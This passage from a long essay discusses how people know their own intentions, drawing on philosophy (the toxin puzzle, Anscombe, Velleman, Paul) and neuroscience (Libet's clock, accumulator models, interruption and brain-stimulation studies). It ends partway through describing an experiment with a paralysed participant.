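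Deciding again would give Daniel a true answer from then on, but would not tell him whether he still had the intention when the question came up. Paul accepts this limit. She thinks people mostly need to know what they intend *now*, because that affects what they will do. Her example is someone who finds that he plans to build a squirrel house and can no longer see why, since the reasons for and against seem about equal. He may reasonably carry on if he remembers deciding to build it. Otherwise, the plan starts to look like somebody else's, and it makes sense for him to reconsider.

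A decision can also fail to produce an intention. Paul imagines Anna, who considers her reputation and her children and decides to end an affair. Her passion for her lover and her loathing of her husband are so strong that she could not bring herself even to try. It is doubtful that she ever intends to end it, though she sincerely thinks she does. Moran's method would lead her to this mistake, and so would Byrne's if she believes that she will break it off. Drawing a conclusion about what one believes guarantees that one has the belief, but nothing comparable guarantees that Anna has the intention.

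On Paul's account, Anna's decision would also mislead her. But because Paul treats the decision as evidence, Anna can weigh it against other evidence, such as a long record of not keeping decisions like this one. A person who knew herself well might say "I've decided to leave him, but I don't think I really intend to". This sounds odd, but it could be true, and she could have good reason to say it.

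### The toxin puzzle

If deciding to do something is enough to give a person the intention to do it, she should be able to form an intention in order to win money. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and the winner will be paid in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

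Earning the money is harder than it first seems, because someone who plans to form the intention and drop it after midnight does not intend to drink the toxin. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to drink it. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" as midnight approaches does not seem to help either.

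Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon she will already have won the money or not, so she will have no good reason to drink.
2. She will have a substantial reason not to drink, because it will make her ill.
3. She knows both of these things tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
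5. So she cannot form the intention, and she cannot win the money.

David Gauthier resists this conclusion by comparing whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than getting neither. If the whole course is rational, drinking is rational as part of it, and she can intend to do it. Levy argues that this defence fails because the money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, since by the afternoon drinking would only make her ill.

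The fourth step has a stranger counterexample. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) describes Ted, who lives under the control of an evil genius that will make him drink any non-fatal liquid toxin nearby. Ted can drink it intentionally or not, but he will drink it. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, which he would need a reason to do. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted decides to stir the toxin into a milk shake tomorrow and drink it. He has no reason to drink it, but he also has no reason to abandon his plan, since he would drink the toxin anyway. So it seems that he intends to drink it, and he wins the money.

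Mele uses the case to suggest that everyone else fails because a person cannot intend to do something while convinced that she won't even try. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks there is a further explanation, which is that ordinary people believe they will have no motive that could explain their drinking when the time comes. Ted expects to have one because he will still have an intention that he has no reason to drop. On either explanation, a person cannot form an intention just by wanting to have it and telling herself that she does.

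Moran's method gives an ordinary person the right answer if she asks whether to *drink* the toxin, not whether to *intend* to drink it. She sees no reason to drink it and concludes that she does not intend to. Ted sees no reason to drink it either, so the same method would lead him to deny an intention he has.

Byrne's rule has a similar result. An ordinary person knows that she will not drink the toxin, so she does not conclude that she intends to. Ted knows that he will drink it, but he already had overwhelming evidence of this from the evil genius before he decided. The exception therefore seems to stop him from using the rule.

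Paul can say that Ted knows what he intends because he has decided, but the ordinary person is a harder case for her. If this person's muttering "I will drink that toxin" were a decision, she would have good grounds for a false belief about her intention. Paul would presumably deny that it is a decision, since the person has not committed herself to anything. But then deciding differs from promising in a way that weakens the comparison. Someone who says "I promise" without planning to keep her word has still made a promise, whereas someone who says "I will drink it" without planning to drink has not made a decision. So to know that she has decided, a person has to know both what she said to herself and whether she meant it.

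## The view that intending is already a kind of knowing

The detection, interpretive and transparency views all treat an intention and a person's knowledge of it as separate. Anscombe rejected this. She held that someone who does something intentionally already knows that she is doing it, and that this knowledge is part of what makes the action intentional.

### Knowledge without observation

Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, quotes an example from Anscombe. She opens a window, and somebody who hears the noise asks what she is doing. She answers, "Opening the window", without first watching her body to see what it is bringing about. But the open window may also throw a spot of light on the wall, and if somebody asks what she is doing to make the light appear, she may have to look before she realises that opening the window caused it. She opened the window intentionally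 but made the spot of light unintentionally, and she knows about the two in different ways. Anscombe calls the first way knowledge "without observation", by which she means without looking or inferring from evidence.

Anscombe's example of a shopper with "butter" on his list shows how such knowledge differs from a report. Suppose he says "I'm buying butter" as he reaches for the margarine. Anscombe writes that the mistake is "not one of judgment but of performance", unless it resulted from a false belief, such as the belief that the tub contained butter. His remark is still false, and it is unclear whether Anscombe thought he could have practical knowledge despite this. In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell develops the contrast by suggesting that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief.

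If Anscombe is right, it is a mistake to ask which of the woman's inner states is her intention to answer the door. When someone asks why she is putting down her book, she could say "I'm answering the door" or "I'm going to answer the door", and Anscombe sees no sharp difference between them. Both explain a small action by placing it in a larger one. Anscombe also describes practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she takes from Thomas Aquinas. On a common reading, she means that the knowledge helps to make the woman's movements the action they are, not that it sets them going. Looking for a mark on an inner state would then be like studying the ink on the shopper's paper to find out why it is a list. The detective following him could have the same word on his paper in the same ink, and the difference lies in how each man uses his.

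This view works best for someone who is already acting. When a person intends to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio, it is hard to say what she is already on the way to doing. The question about inner states also does not always seem mistaken. The philosopher David Velleman describes a man walking through Manhattan who suddenly realises he does not know what he is doing. He stops and looks around, but he cannot work out from the traffic and street signs where he was going. It seems reasonable for him to ask which errand brought him there.

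### How the eyes can help

Anscombe herself raised a difficulty about a man painting a wall yellow. He is not painting it yellow unless yellow paint is reaching the wall, and he seems to know this by looking. Anscombe rejected the reply that he counts as painting it yellow as long as he thinks he is, calling it a "false avenue of escape". Schwenkler points out that a man who has picked up white paint by accident is only trying to paint the wall yellow.

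Schwenkler accepts that the painter relies on his eyes but denies that this makes him an observer. He borrows an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy, who compared an orchestra's conductor with someone who merely listens. Both hear the music, but the conductor listens to control what happens next. If the strings fall behind, he tries to correct them. On this account, knowledge is practical because it helps guide the action, regardless of where the knowledge comes from.

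Anscombe's own example of a pump supports him. She imagines moving a handle to keep an object level, which takes a little practice. She can see the object and say exactly what she is doing to it, but she can say hardly anything about how her arm is moving. If she sees the object tilt, she adjusts. By contrast, a man crossing a road may notice that he is setting off the traffic lights. This knowledge does not guide his steps, and he would keep walking if the lights stopped responding, so he is not operating them intentionally.

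Schwenkler's account is convincing about actions in progress, but it brings back the problem of causal role. The man's knowledge is practical because of its effects, including those it would have if he began to drift into the traffic. He can cross the road without knowing about these effects, but to *say* that he means to cross and does not mean to change the lights, he needs some grasp of the difference. He could imagine the lights failing and ask himself whether he would do anything about it, but his answer would be a prediction about himself, and it could be wrong.

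### Beliefs that make themselves true

Other philosophers accept Anscombe's link between intention and knowledge but still treat intention as a mental state. They hold that an intention is, or includes, a belief about what one is doing or will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this view.

In his early theory (1989), Velleman defines intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations" that a person wants to fulfil and that represent themselves as such. The mechanism depends on a general desire for self-knowledge. Suppose Daniel comes to expect to run at dawn. If he stays in bed, he will be doing something he did not expect and perhaps cannot make sense of. His desire to know what he is doing therefore gives him an extra motive to run, and running makes his expectation true. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim that operates below the level of a person's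 wishes.

Kieran Setiya, like Gilbert Harman before him, holds that the belief itself has the power to motivate. On this view, Daniel's belief that he will run is an intention because it can guide and motivate him through practical thinking. In a simpler theory that paired an ordinary belief with an ordinary desire, the desire would do the motivating, and the belief would only register what the desire was bringing about, much like the output of a detector.

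On these theories, a state may be both a belief and an intention, so Daniel's typing task becomes telling a belief that will bring about its own truth from an ordinary prediction. At eleven at night, he may believe that he will run at dawn and also that he will be yawning at his desk by noon. Both beliefs are about his own future, but only the first leads him to set an alarm.

A belief can make itself true without being an intention. A man who expects to lie awake may worry about it so much that he does, without intending to. Even an intention can come true in the wrong way. In one example philosophers discuss, a man intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice, but the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes before he can do it on purpose. So to count as an intention, a belief must be able to bring about the action through planning and control. This is a causal role, so Roche's argument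 about inspection still applies.

The theories do have an advantage. If Daniel's intention includes the belief that he will run, he can tell his sister "I'm going to run" without classifying his mental state. He needs to classify it only if she asks whhe means to run or merely expects to. Byrne's rule also had difficulty with this distinction, since it depended on telling which beliefs about the future rest on evidence.

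### The man with the carbon paper

Donald Davidson's most famous objection concerns a man who writes on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them, so that the pressure of his pen copies the words onto the sheets below. The man intends to make ten legible copies, but he does not believe "with any confidence" that he is succeeding (quoted in Shepherd and Carter 2022). Davidson says that if the man does succeed, he has certainly made the copies intentionally. So a person can apparently intend to do something, and do it, without believing that he is doing it.

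According to Kirley's *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, philosophers long agreed that cases like this refuted Anscombe's claim about knowledge. Defenders of the link with belief have several replies.

One reply is that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies, and he does believe that he is trying. But if he pressed hard and made seven, he would have tried, and he would hardly say he had done everything he intended. The reply looks even weaker for someone who intends to post some bills on the way to work but knows how forgetful he is. He may not believe that he will even try.

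Setiya treats belief as a matter of degree. In his example, a man recovering from paralysis tries to clench his numb hand behind his back, without knowing whether it is moving. Setiya suggests that intending to act makes a person more confident that he is acting than he would otherwise be. This seems true of the copier, who would expect to make no copies if he did not intend to make any. But it weakens the view considerably, because if the intention raises his confidence from zero to 30%, he is still far from thinking "I am making ten copies", and it is odd to call his state of mind practical knowledge.

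A more recent defence relies on verb tenses. A person can be crossing a road even if a car is about to stop her from reaching the other side. Likewise, the copier may know that he *is making* ten copies without knowing that he will *have made* them. This helps if he can check the stack and press again, but less if he has only one attempt, because some failures show that the action was never under way. Schwenkler quotes Kevin Falvey's example of someone who puts a kettle on a stove that does not work. When she learns this, she should say that she was trying to make tea, not that she was making it. The copier's doubt may be of this kind, since for all he knows the tenth sheet is too deep for any pen to mark.

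Schwenkler drops the requirement of actual knowledge. He thinks the man makes the copies intentionally because he is ready to use any information he gets. If the man saw that only seven sheets had taken the ink, he would press harder, or at least be annoyed. This seems the best description of the case, but it departs from Anscombe, who did not think anyone could act intentionally without knowing what he was doing.

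The copier is certain what he intends, although he is unsure about the tenth sheet. Even if every intention included some belief about what will happen, his certainty about his intention could not come from his confidence in that belief, because he has so little confidence in it.

### What entitles anyone to such beliefs?

Grice's remark about "I intend to do it, but I might not" supports a link between intention and belief, but he objected that making the belief part of the intention would make decision a case of "licensed wishful thinking". At half past ten Daniel has no good evidence that he will run. On these theories, deciding to run at eleven makes him believe that he will, even though he has learned nothing new about the weather, his legs or his record of early mornings.

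Velleman and Harman reply that Daniel does not need the evidence before he forms the intention. Once he has the intention, he can know that he has it and that his intentions usually lead to action, and these two facts support his belief. Critics compare this to a leap of faith. Someone at the edge of a chasm might have no evidence that she can jump it, but know that she would succeed if she believed she could. It is doubtful that this would entitle her to believe it. The reply also creates a problem for any theory of self-knowledge. If Daniel's belief is justified partly because he knows what he intends, the justified belief cannot also explain how he knows it.

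Setiya answers that people are exempt from the usual demand for evidence when they exercise know-how. Someone who knows how to paint a wall, and knows that she has this ability, may believe that she is painting it simply because she has decided to. Schwenkler objects that skilled people still fail. A good painter who wants a perfectly uniform yellow may have to look at the wall to see whether she is getting it. Know-how seems to help Daniel even less, because he has never doubted that he can run but has reason to doubt that he will get out of bed.

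### Bratman and Paul on keeping intention and belief apart

Bratman raises a different objection, which he calls "the problem of promiscuity". On Velleman's theory, people have a general tendency to do what they expect to do. But they also expect to do many things they do not intend, such as tripping over a step or mispronouncing a word, and the tendency should push them towards these as well. A woman who expects to trip on the rug would satisfy her desire for self-knowledge by tripping, yet in fact she will step carefully. Velleman's definition does add that the expectation must come from a wish to fulfil it, but Bratman's objection concerns the source of the motivation. If a desire to have one's expectations confirmed can get Daniel out of bed, it is hard to see why it should not also move the woman to trip.

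Bratman's work on planning raises a second problem. Since Daniel needs the 6.40 bus to get to his marathon, he ought to intend to take it. Some philosophers think that theories based on belief can explain this, because someone who believes that he will run and that running requires the bus ought to conclude that he will take it. But this only requires Daniel to *believe* that he will be on the bus, which he could do by predicting that his sister will drag him aboard. These theories still have to explain why he should form an intention rather than an ordinary belief about the bus.

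Unlike these theories, Sarah Paul treats a person's belief about what she is doing as a conclusion from her intention, not a part of it. In Schwenkler's summary of the main argument of Paul's *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009), a person first knows what she intends and then infers, usually without noticing, what she is doing. The other premises of this inference are that she usually does what she intends, that she is able to do it, and that nothing in the circumstances seems likely to stop her. This easily explains the case of the copier, who knows what he intends but does not conclude that he is succeeding because he lacks the premise that his pen is strong enough.

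Schwenkler has two objections. In the first, someone is steering a boat through a narrow passage in a storm. She has good reason to doubt that the boat is going where she intends, so she has to look, yet she is steering it intentionally. This shows that Paul's inference cannot be the only way people know what they are doing, though it seems Paul could add what the sailor sees to the premises. The second objection is that an observer who knew the sailor's intention could draw the same inference equally well, so the sailor would have no special knowledge of her *action*. It is not clear that this is a fault. If Daniel's sister knew for certain that he intended to run, she might be a better judge than he is of whether he would. *Alienation or Regress* (2020) raises a different objection to Paul, that an account based on inference either alienates agents from their own actions or leads to a vicious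 regress.

Paul's division at least shows how much remains to be explained. The whole inference depends on its first premise, that the person knows what she intends, and Paul relies on her account of conscious decisions to support that premise.

### Goals as predictions

A similar idea has become influential in neuroscience. According to predictive processing theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce prediction error, the difference between the predictions and the signals. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, explain that it can do this either by revising a prediction to match the world or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. On the boldest versions of the theory, a goal is just a prediction that the brain makes true through movement. A hungry rat, on this view, presses a lever because it expects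 not to be hungry and so expects to press.

The same error could disappear in either of two ways. Suppose the woman has reached the door and her hand is 40 centimetres from the handle. Her brain predicts that her hand is already on the handle, but the signals from her arm place it 40 centimetres away, so the error is 40 centimetres. If her brain revises the prediction to match the signals, the error vanishes and her hand stays where it is. If her hand moves to the handle instead, the error vanishes because the signals now match the prediction.

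Precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or a signal, decides between the two. In a simple version, the brain takes a weighted average:

new prediction = *w* × old prediction + (1 − *w*) × sensory signal

If *w* is 0.1, the new prediction is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0 = 4. Revising the prediction has removed 36 centimetres of the error, leaving 4 for movement to remove. If *w* is 0.9, the new prediction is 36, so movement has to remove most of the error. For the hand to travel the whole way, *w* must be very close to 1, so the brain must almost ignore the signals about the hand's actual position.

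In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark conclude that there is "no essential difference" between goals and predictions. Whether a state works like a belief or like a goal depends on its precision, which can change. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz may work to make that true, but if she keeps failing she may revise the prediction, and the goal becomes an ordinary belief. Andy Clark, in *Beyond desire?* (2019), also argues that a single construct can play both roles.

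The predictive theory is close to Velleman's, but Velleman still needed a desire, or at least an aim, to motivate people to fulfil their expectations. The predictive theory removes desires altogether. It also applies to states that nobody would call intentions, such as an expectation of normal blood sugar.

It also suggests a candidate for the marker that a detector would need, because the brain supposedly already estimates precision. But high precision alone would be a poor sign of intention, since the brain would also give great weight to an ordinary forecast that a person was extremely confident of. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that precise predictions about the position of the body are especially able to cause movement. That may distinguish the prediction behind a reach from a forecast about the weather, but it would not obviously identify Daniel's intention at eleven, when no prediction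 about his legs is moving them.

### Can one state do both jobs?

Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum. In the formula, raising *w* for the prediction lowers 1 − *w* for the senses. A prediction weighted heavily enough to move the woman's hand would therefore respond too little to her senses to track where the hand is. But she can want her hand on the handle while knowing that it is still by her side, and she can watch her arm and correct it if something knocks it off course. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem about speech, since speakers also need feedback while they talk.

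Yon and colleagues add two clinical examples. People with an addiction may feel compelled to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect. Both cases are easier to describe if wanting and expecting are separate.

Colin Klein's criticism starts from the dark room problem. If the brain only works to avoid prediction errors, a person should be happy to sit for ever in a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise her. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that this is a serious problem for theories that use predictions alone. In a short note in *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) complains that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" to explain why anyone leaves.

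The standard answer is that people have optimistic predictions that resist revision. The woman in the dark room expects to be well fed, so as she grows hungry the error increases until she goes to find food. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) develops an answer of this type, in which the brain gives certain "first priors" priority over its other predictions. But *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum) reports a further argument from Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist revision, or a long thirst would teach the person that she does not drink. Yet she must drop it at once when she learns that the water is contaminated. A theory with separate desires can say that she stops wanting the water and keeps her other beliefs, while a theory without them seems to need an enormous list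 of exceptions to the prediction.

Junker and colleagues think the two sides are often talking about different theories. Besides the version with optimistic predictions, there is a newer one, from 2015 work by Karl Friston and others, in which the brain compares possible courses of action, called policies. It scores each policy on how much uncertainty the policy would leave and how far its likely results are from the outcomes the creature prefers. The creature tends to choose the policy with the lowest total score.

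Junker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a creature that prefers to see red but finds only blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Its expectations and preferences are in separate stores, and experience changes the expectations without changing the preferences. They conclude that such a creature has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, even if researchers call both "prior beliefs".

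This seems right about the red and blue creature, but whether preferences and expectations stay separate depends on how preferences change. Junker and colleagues discuss one set of simulations in which creatures learned to prefer whatever they observed most often. They compare this to a diner who picks dishes at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it for life. In such a creature, preferences and expectations would soon coincide, so storing them separately is not enough, and they also need different learning rules.

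Even the newer theory has no obvious place for intentions. A preferred outcome is more like a wish, since the woman with her leg in plaster may still prefer to be at the door. A better candidate is the policy the brain selects, but Junker and colleagues note that treating this as the intention would reduce intentions to combinations of beliefs and desires, which Bratman rejects. The older theory has more trouble because it cannot easily explain how a shopper picks one of twenty identical cans of soup when every option is equally precise.

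If intentions are selected policies, Velleman was right in a sense. In these models, the brain selects a policy by calculating the probability that it will follow each one, so the state that moves the body is also, formally, an expectation about what the creature will do. It differs from a forecast because the brain calculates it partly from the creature's preferences, whereas a forecast would rest on evidence such as how often the creature has acted that way before. To tell the two apart, Daniel would need some access to how his brain arrived at the expectation that he will run.

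## Is there anything to detect before we act? Timing and brain stimulation

If the detection view is right, the brain must contain some signal of an intention before the person acts, and her reports should depend on that signal. Some versions of the retrospective claim hold that people work out what they intended from what they do. If so, their reports should change with what happens after they act. Neuroscientists have tested both predictions, mostly by asking people when they first wanted to move a finger or a wrist. The interpretive view makes a less definite prediction, because inner speech and other evidence can come before an action.

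### Libet's clock

The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet devised the best-known experiment. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to watch a spot of light that went round a clock face every 2.56 seconds. The students flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, and most were told to let the urge come without planning. A few seconds after each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. The recording from a single movement was not usable, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

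Libet and colleagues analysed data from five students, who reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. When the students recalled no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, roughly 350 milliseconds before the reported wanting. When they had planned some of the movements, it began about a second before the movement. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

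The detection view can largely accommodate this result, since the students still placed their awareness before the movement, and a detector might take a third of a second to register an intention. It would be more worrying if the reports did not measure awareness. Libet and colleagues checked this by asking students to time other events on the same clock. On average, the students placed a faint pulse to the hand 47 milliseconds before it happened, and their own movements 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active. Errors of this size would not close the gap of 350 milliseconds, but they show that people's timings can be wrong by a substantial fraction of the 200 milliseconds in question.

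Three of the five students also said that a few of their movements had surprised them, because they had noticed no urge beforehand. This is some evidence that they were not simply assuming an urge came before every movement. But the students gave every report after moving, so the experiment could not show what they would have said if asked earlier.

### A decision or accumulated noise?

Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the start of a process that leads to movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) explained the potential differently in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*. In their model, telling a person to move at some point gives the person's brain a weak, steady push towards moving. Random fluctuations add to or subtract from this push, and the person moves when the total reaches a threshold.

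Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, give a version with numbers. At each moment, activity changes at a rate of

0.11 − 0.5 × current activity + noise

The first number is the steady push, and the second term is a leak that grows as activity rises. They cancel when activity reaches 0.22, since 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11. Without noise, activity would settle there, below the movement threshold of 0.298, and the person would never move. She moves when a run of upward fluctuations carries activity over the threshold.

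The model explains why a build-up appears in the average even if no event started it. Suppose a river rises and falls at random, and someone records the water level in the hour before each flood. The average of these records will rise smoothly towards the flood because every record ends in one. Researchers select their data in the same way when they average the brain activity before each movement. Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by interrupting people with a sound at unpredictable times and asking them to respond quickly. As the model predicted, a slow build-up preceded the fast responses, although these people could not have been preparing for a sound they did not expect.

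If this is right, Libet's students committed to moving immediately only when activity crossed the threshold. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts that crossing at about 150 milliseconds before the action, close to when the students reported wanting to move, so they had not overlooked an intention that was already half a second old. A detector would then be working more or less on time, but would have nothing definite to detect much earlier.

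The model is not the only explanation of the readiness potential. Bogler and others have argued, according to Gavenas and colleagues, that a steady climb whose speed varies from trial to trial would also produce its shape. But there are other reasons to doubt that the readiness potential is a sign of conscious intention. Several studies with Libet's clock found no correlation between when the readiness potential began and when people said they had wanted to move. *Chasing the Rainbow* reports that it also precedes movements that people make under hypnotic suggestion and do not feel they intended. So a detector that relied on the readiness potential alone would report intentions to people who did not think they had any.

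### Reports that depend on what happens later

In *We infer rather than perceive the moment we decided to act*, William Banks and Eve Isham tested whether people use later events to work out when they decided. In their experiment, which the review *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes, people pressed a button and heard a tone between 5 and 60 milliseconds later. The later the tone came, the later they said they had decided to press, even though the tone could not have affected a decision they had already made.

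Hakwan Lau and colleagues instead stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse 200 milliseconds after a movement, and this too changed the time at which people said they had intended to move. So at least part of the process that produces these reports takes place after the action.

Later events can also change when people think they *acted*. In an experiment described in *A HTML5 open source tool to conduct studies based on Libet's clock*, 57 people pressed a key and received feedback either at once or half a second later. When the feedback was delayed, they judged the key press to have happened about 37 milliseconds later than when it was immediate. This is a small to medium effect (d = 0.46 in the main analysis, where d is the difference relative to the variation between people). They used the feedback to estimate when they had pressed the key, but they didn't need it to know that they had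 pressed it.

A witness who gets the time of a phone call wrong because she remembers a clock striking afterwards still received the call. Similarly, people may be wrong about when they made a decision but right that they made it. The results of Banks and Isham and of Lau and colleagues therefore support a limited retrospective claim, that people partly reconstruct the *time* of a decision. They don't show that people reconstruct the fact that they decided, because nobody in these experiments had to say whether they had intended to move.

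Another finding suggests that knowledge of deciding to move is separable from knowledge of moving. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that some patients with damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, become aware of deciding to move only as they start moving. We would expect roughly this if the damage had impaired an early signal and left the patients to rely on the movement itself. But the damage might also have impaired their ability to attend to the signal and the clock at the same time.

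### Asking people before they move

Researchers can interrupt people to find out what they know before an action. In *The timing of the conscious intention to move*, Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008) played tones at random while people made movements whenever they chose. If people already intended to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they could ignore the tone.

The timing came from the pattern of tones, so nobody had to read a clock. A tone three seconds before a movement would usually have no effect, because the person would not yet intend to move. A tone one second before would make her cancel the movement, so it would never appear in the records. The recorded movements should therefore have a period before them with unusually few tones, and the start of that period shows when people could first tell that they intended to move. Matsuhashi and Hallett put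 it at 1.42 seconds before the movement, more than a second earlier than Libet's estimate.

They explained the difference with two thresholds. When preparation crosses the lower one, a person can recognise her intention if something prompts her to check. She notices it without a prompt only when preparation crosses the higher one. This would suit a detection theorist, since Nichols and Stich's mechanism also needs something to activate it.

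However, the estimate assumes that people can check their intentions instantly. Gavenas and colleagues point out that if checking took 300 milliseconds, the estimate would be 300 milliseconds too early. It also assumes that the tone does not disturb the process that leads to movement. A person who hears a tone and wonders whether she is about to move may partly make up her mind in answering, like Daniel when his sister asks about the morning.

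### A finding that did not replicate

In 2019 Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues seemed to find the signal behind these early reports. They interrupted people at random moments and asked whether they had begun preparing to move. Something like a readiness potential preceded the interruptions when people answered yes, but not when they answered no. The following year, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to time the interruptions by brain activity. People were more likely to report an intention when the computer had detected a readiness potential.

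Gavenas and colleagues explain a flaw in the first study. People answered yes by making the movement at once. The tone must sometimes have come when a movement was already too far advanced to stop, and that movement would have looked like a yes. A late readiness potential precedes such a movement whether or not the person knows it is coming. When Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues ran a new version in 2023, in which people answered with the other hand, the difference disappeared.

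Gavenas and colleagues designed their own experiment to separate the two cases. They told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they wanted. If a tone sounded first, the students had to avoid pressing the key and say whether they had been preparing to move. They said yes after 27% of the tones, no after 40%, and were unsure after 9%. After the remaining 24%, they pressed the key within 200 milliseconds, too soon to have stopped themselves.

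The researchers had usable readiness potentials from 20 of the students. A clear build-up preceded the presses that students failed to stop. But before the tone, activity was much the same whether the students later said yes or no. The Bayes factor was 0.091, so the data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When the researchers counted the failures to stop as yes answers, the build-up reappeared in the yes group. This is strong evidence that the design produced the original finding.

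The students may still have had another signal to rely on. Low beta brain rhythms were weaker over the motor cortex before yes answers than before no answers, and these rhythms usually weaken when people prepare to move. The 2023 study had also pointed to beta rhythms. But the evidence is mixed, because a standard test gave a significant difference (p = 0.004) while the Bayes factor was 0.71, which hardly favours either a difference or no difference.

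Gavenas and colleagues also ran simulations that assumed people answer by checking whether activity rises or falls in the 200 milliseconds *after* the tone. Since the fluctuations are random, activity after the tone depends very little on activity before it, which would explain why earlier activity did not differ. A student's answer to "Were you preparing when the tone occurred?" would then be a reconstruction based on what happened after the tone, even though she had not acted yet. The researchers think it more likely that people use a different signal, such as the beta rhythms.

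Students were more likely to say they had been preparing if the tone came later in the trial. Gavenas and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers were meaningful, but they do not discuss another explanation. An interpretive theorist would expect the same pattern, because a student who knows that she usually presses after about four seconds could reason that, since nearly four seconds had passed, she was probably getting ready.

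### Interrupting people who are looking for words

*Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) asked people about their intentions during a task with a goal, which is less odd than asking about a key press made for no reason. Across two experiments, 51 fast typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Sometimes a beep interrupted them between words, and they were asked, "Were you about to type your next word?" Anyone who said yes then had to give the word.

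Because the interrupted words were never typed, the researchers used the gaps between the typist's other words to estimate when each one would have been typed. People became more likely than not to report an intention 1.08 seconds before that time in the first experiment and 1.30 seconds before it in the second. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, running from about 0.4 to 1.8 seconds across the two experiments. Correcting for a bias in the method raised both estimates to about 1.8 or 1.9 seconds. The exact time is therefore very uncertain.

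In the 26 people with usable recordings, a signal resembling the readiness potential was stronger before the beep when they answered yes (d = 0.53). This seems to conflict with the results of Gavenas and colleagues, but the tasks were different, and searching for words may involve preparation that an arbitrary key press does not. The signal was also stronger than it was before uninterrupted typing, although it should have been weaker if the beeps were catching the ordinary readiness potential at random moments.

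A second signal is more interesting because it concerns *what* people intended. Touch typists press F with the left hand and N with the right, so someone about to type "frog" should prepare a different hand from someone about to type "newt". Before the beep, brain activity tended to shift towards the side that controls the hand for the word the person later gave. The effect was modest (d = 0.40, p = 0.03 on a one-sided test), and it was not significant when the researchers reanalysed 20 of the participants in another way. If the effect is real, at least some people had chosen a word before anyone asked about it, and reported it correctly.

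Huang and colleagues conclude that experiences of intention are not merely made up afterwards, and that people can, at least in part, read them from the preparation itself. The first conclusion seems right for these reports, since the typists had not typed the word and so could not infer their intention from having typed it. The evidence does not fully support the second. A typist who has just thought of a newt knows that the game is to type every animal she thinks of, so she can conclude that she was about to type "newt" without detecting what kind of state she was in. To test whether she can detect this, the experimenters would need a game in which players were meant to type only some of the words that came to mind.

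### Urges and intentions without movement

People sometimes report an intention to move without moving, so these reports don't always depend on a later movement. Itzhak Fried's team electrically stimulated frontal areas of the brain, and Michel Desmurget's team stimulated parietal areas. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) note in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* that people reported an urge to move in both cases.

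These reports show that brain activity can produce a feeling of being about to act. They are weaker evidence about intentions, because the current comes from outside and has no connection with the person's plans. What it produces may be more like an itch than a decision. The result is also consistent with the interpretive view, on which people can feel their urges directly.

Recordings from single brain cells come closer to a signal a detector could use. In 2011 Fried and colleagues found cells in frontal areas whose activity changed 0.7 to 1.5 seconds before the time at which people said they had felt the urge to move. But these studies use the same sort of clock report as Libet's, and an ordinary movement follows every urge in them. To separate intention from movement, researchers need someone whose intentions do not automatically move his body.

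Noel and colleagues worked with such a person, a 27-year-old man whose spinal injury had left him unable to move his hands. He had 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. A brain–machine interface learned to recognise when he was trying to close his hand and then stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. In the experiment he held a ball, squeezed it whenever he felt the urge, and heard a tone 300 milliseconds later. Then he used a clock like Libet's to report when he had intended to squeeze, when his hand had moved or when the tone had sounded.

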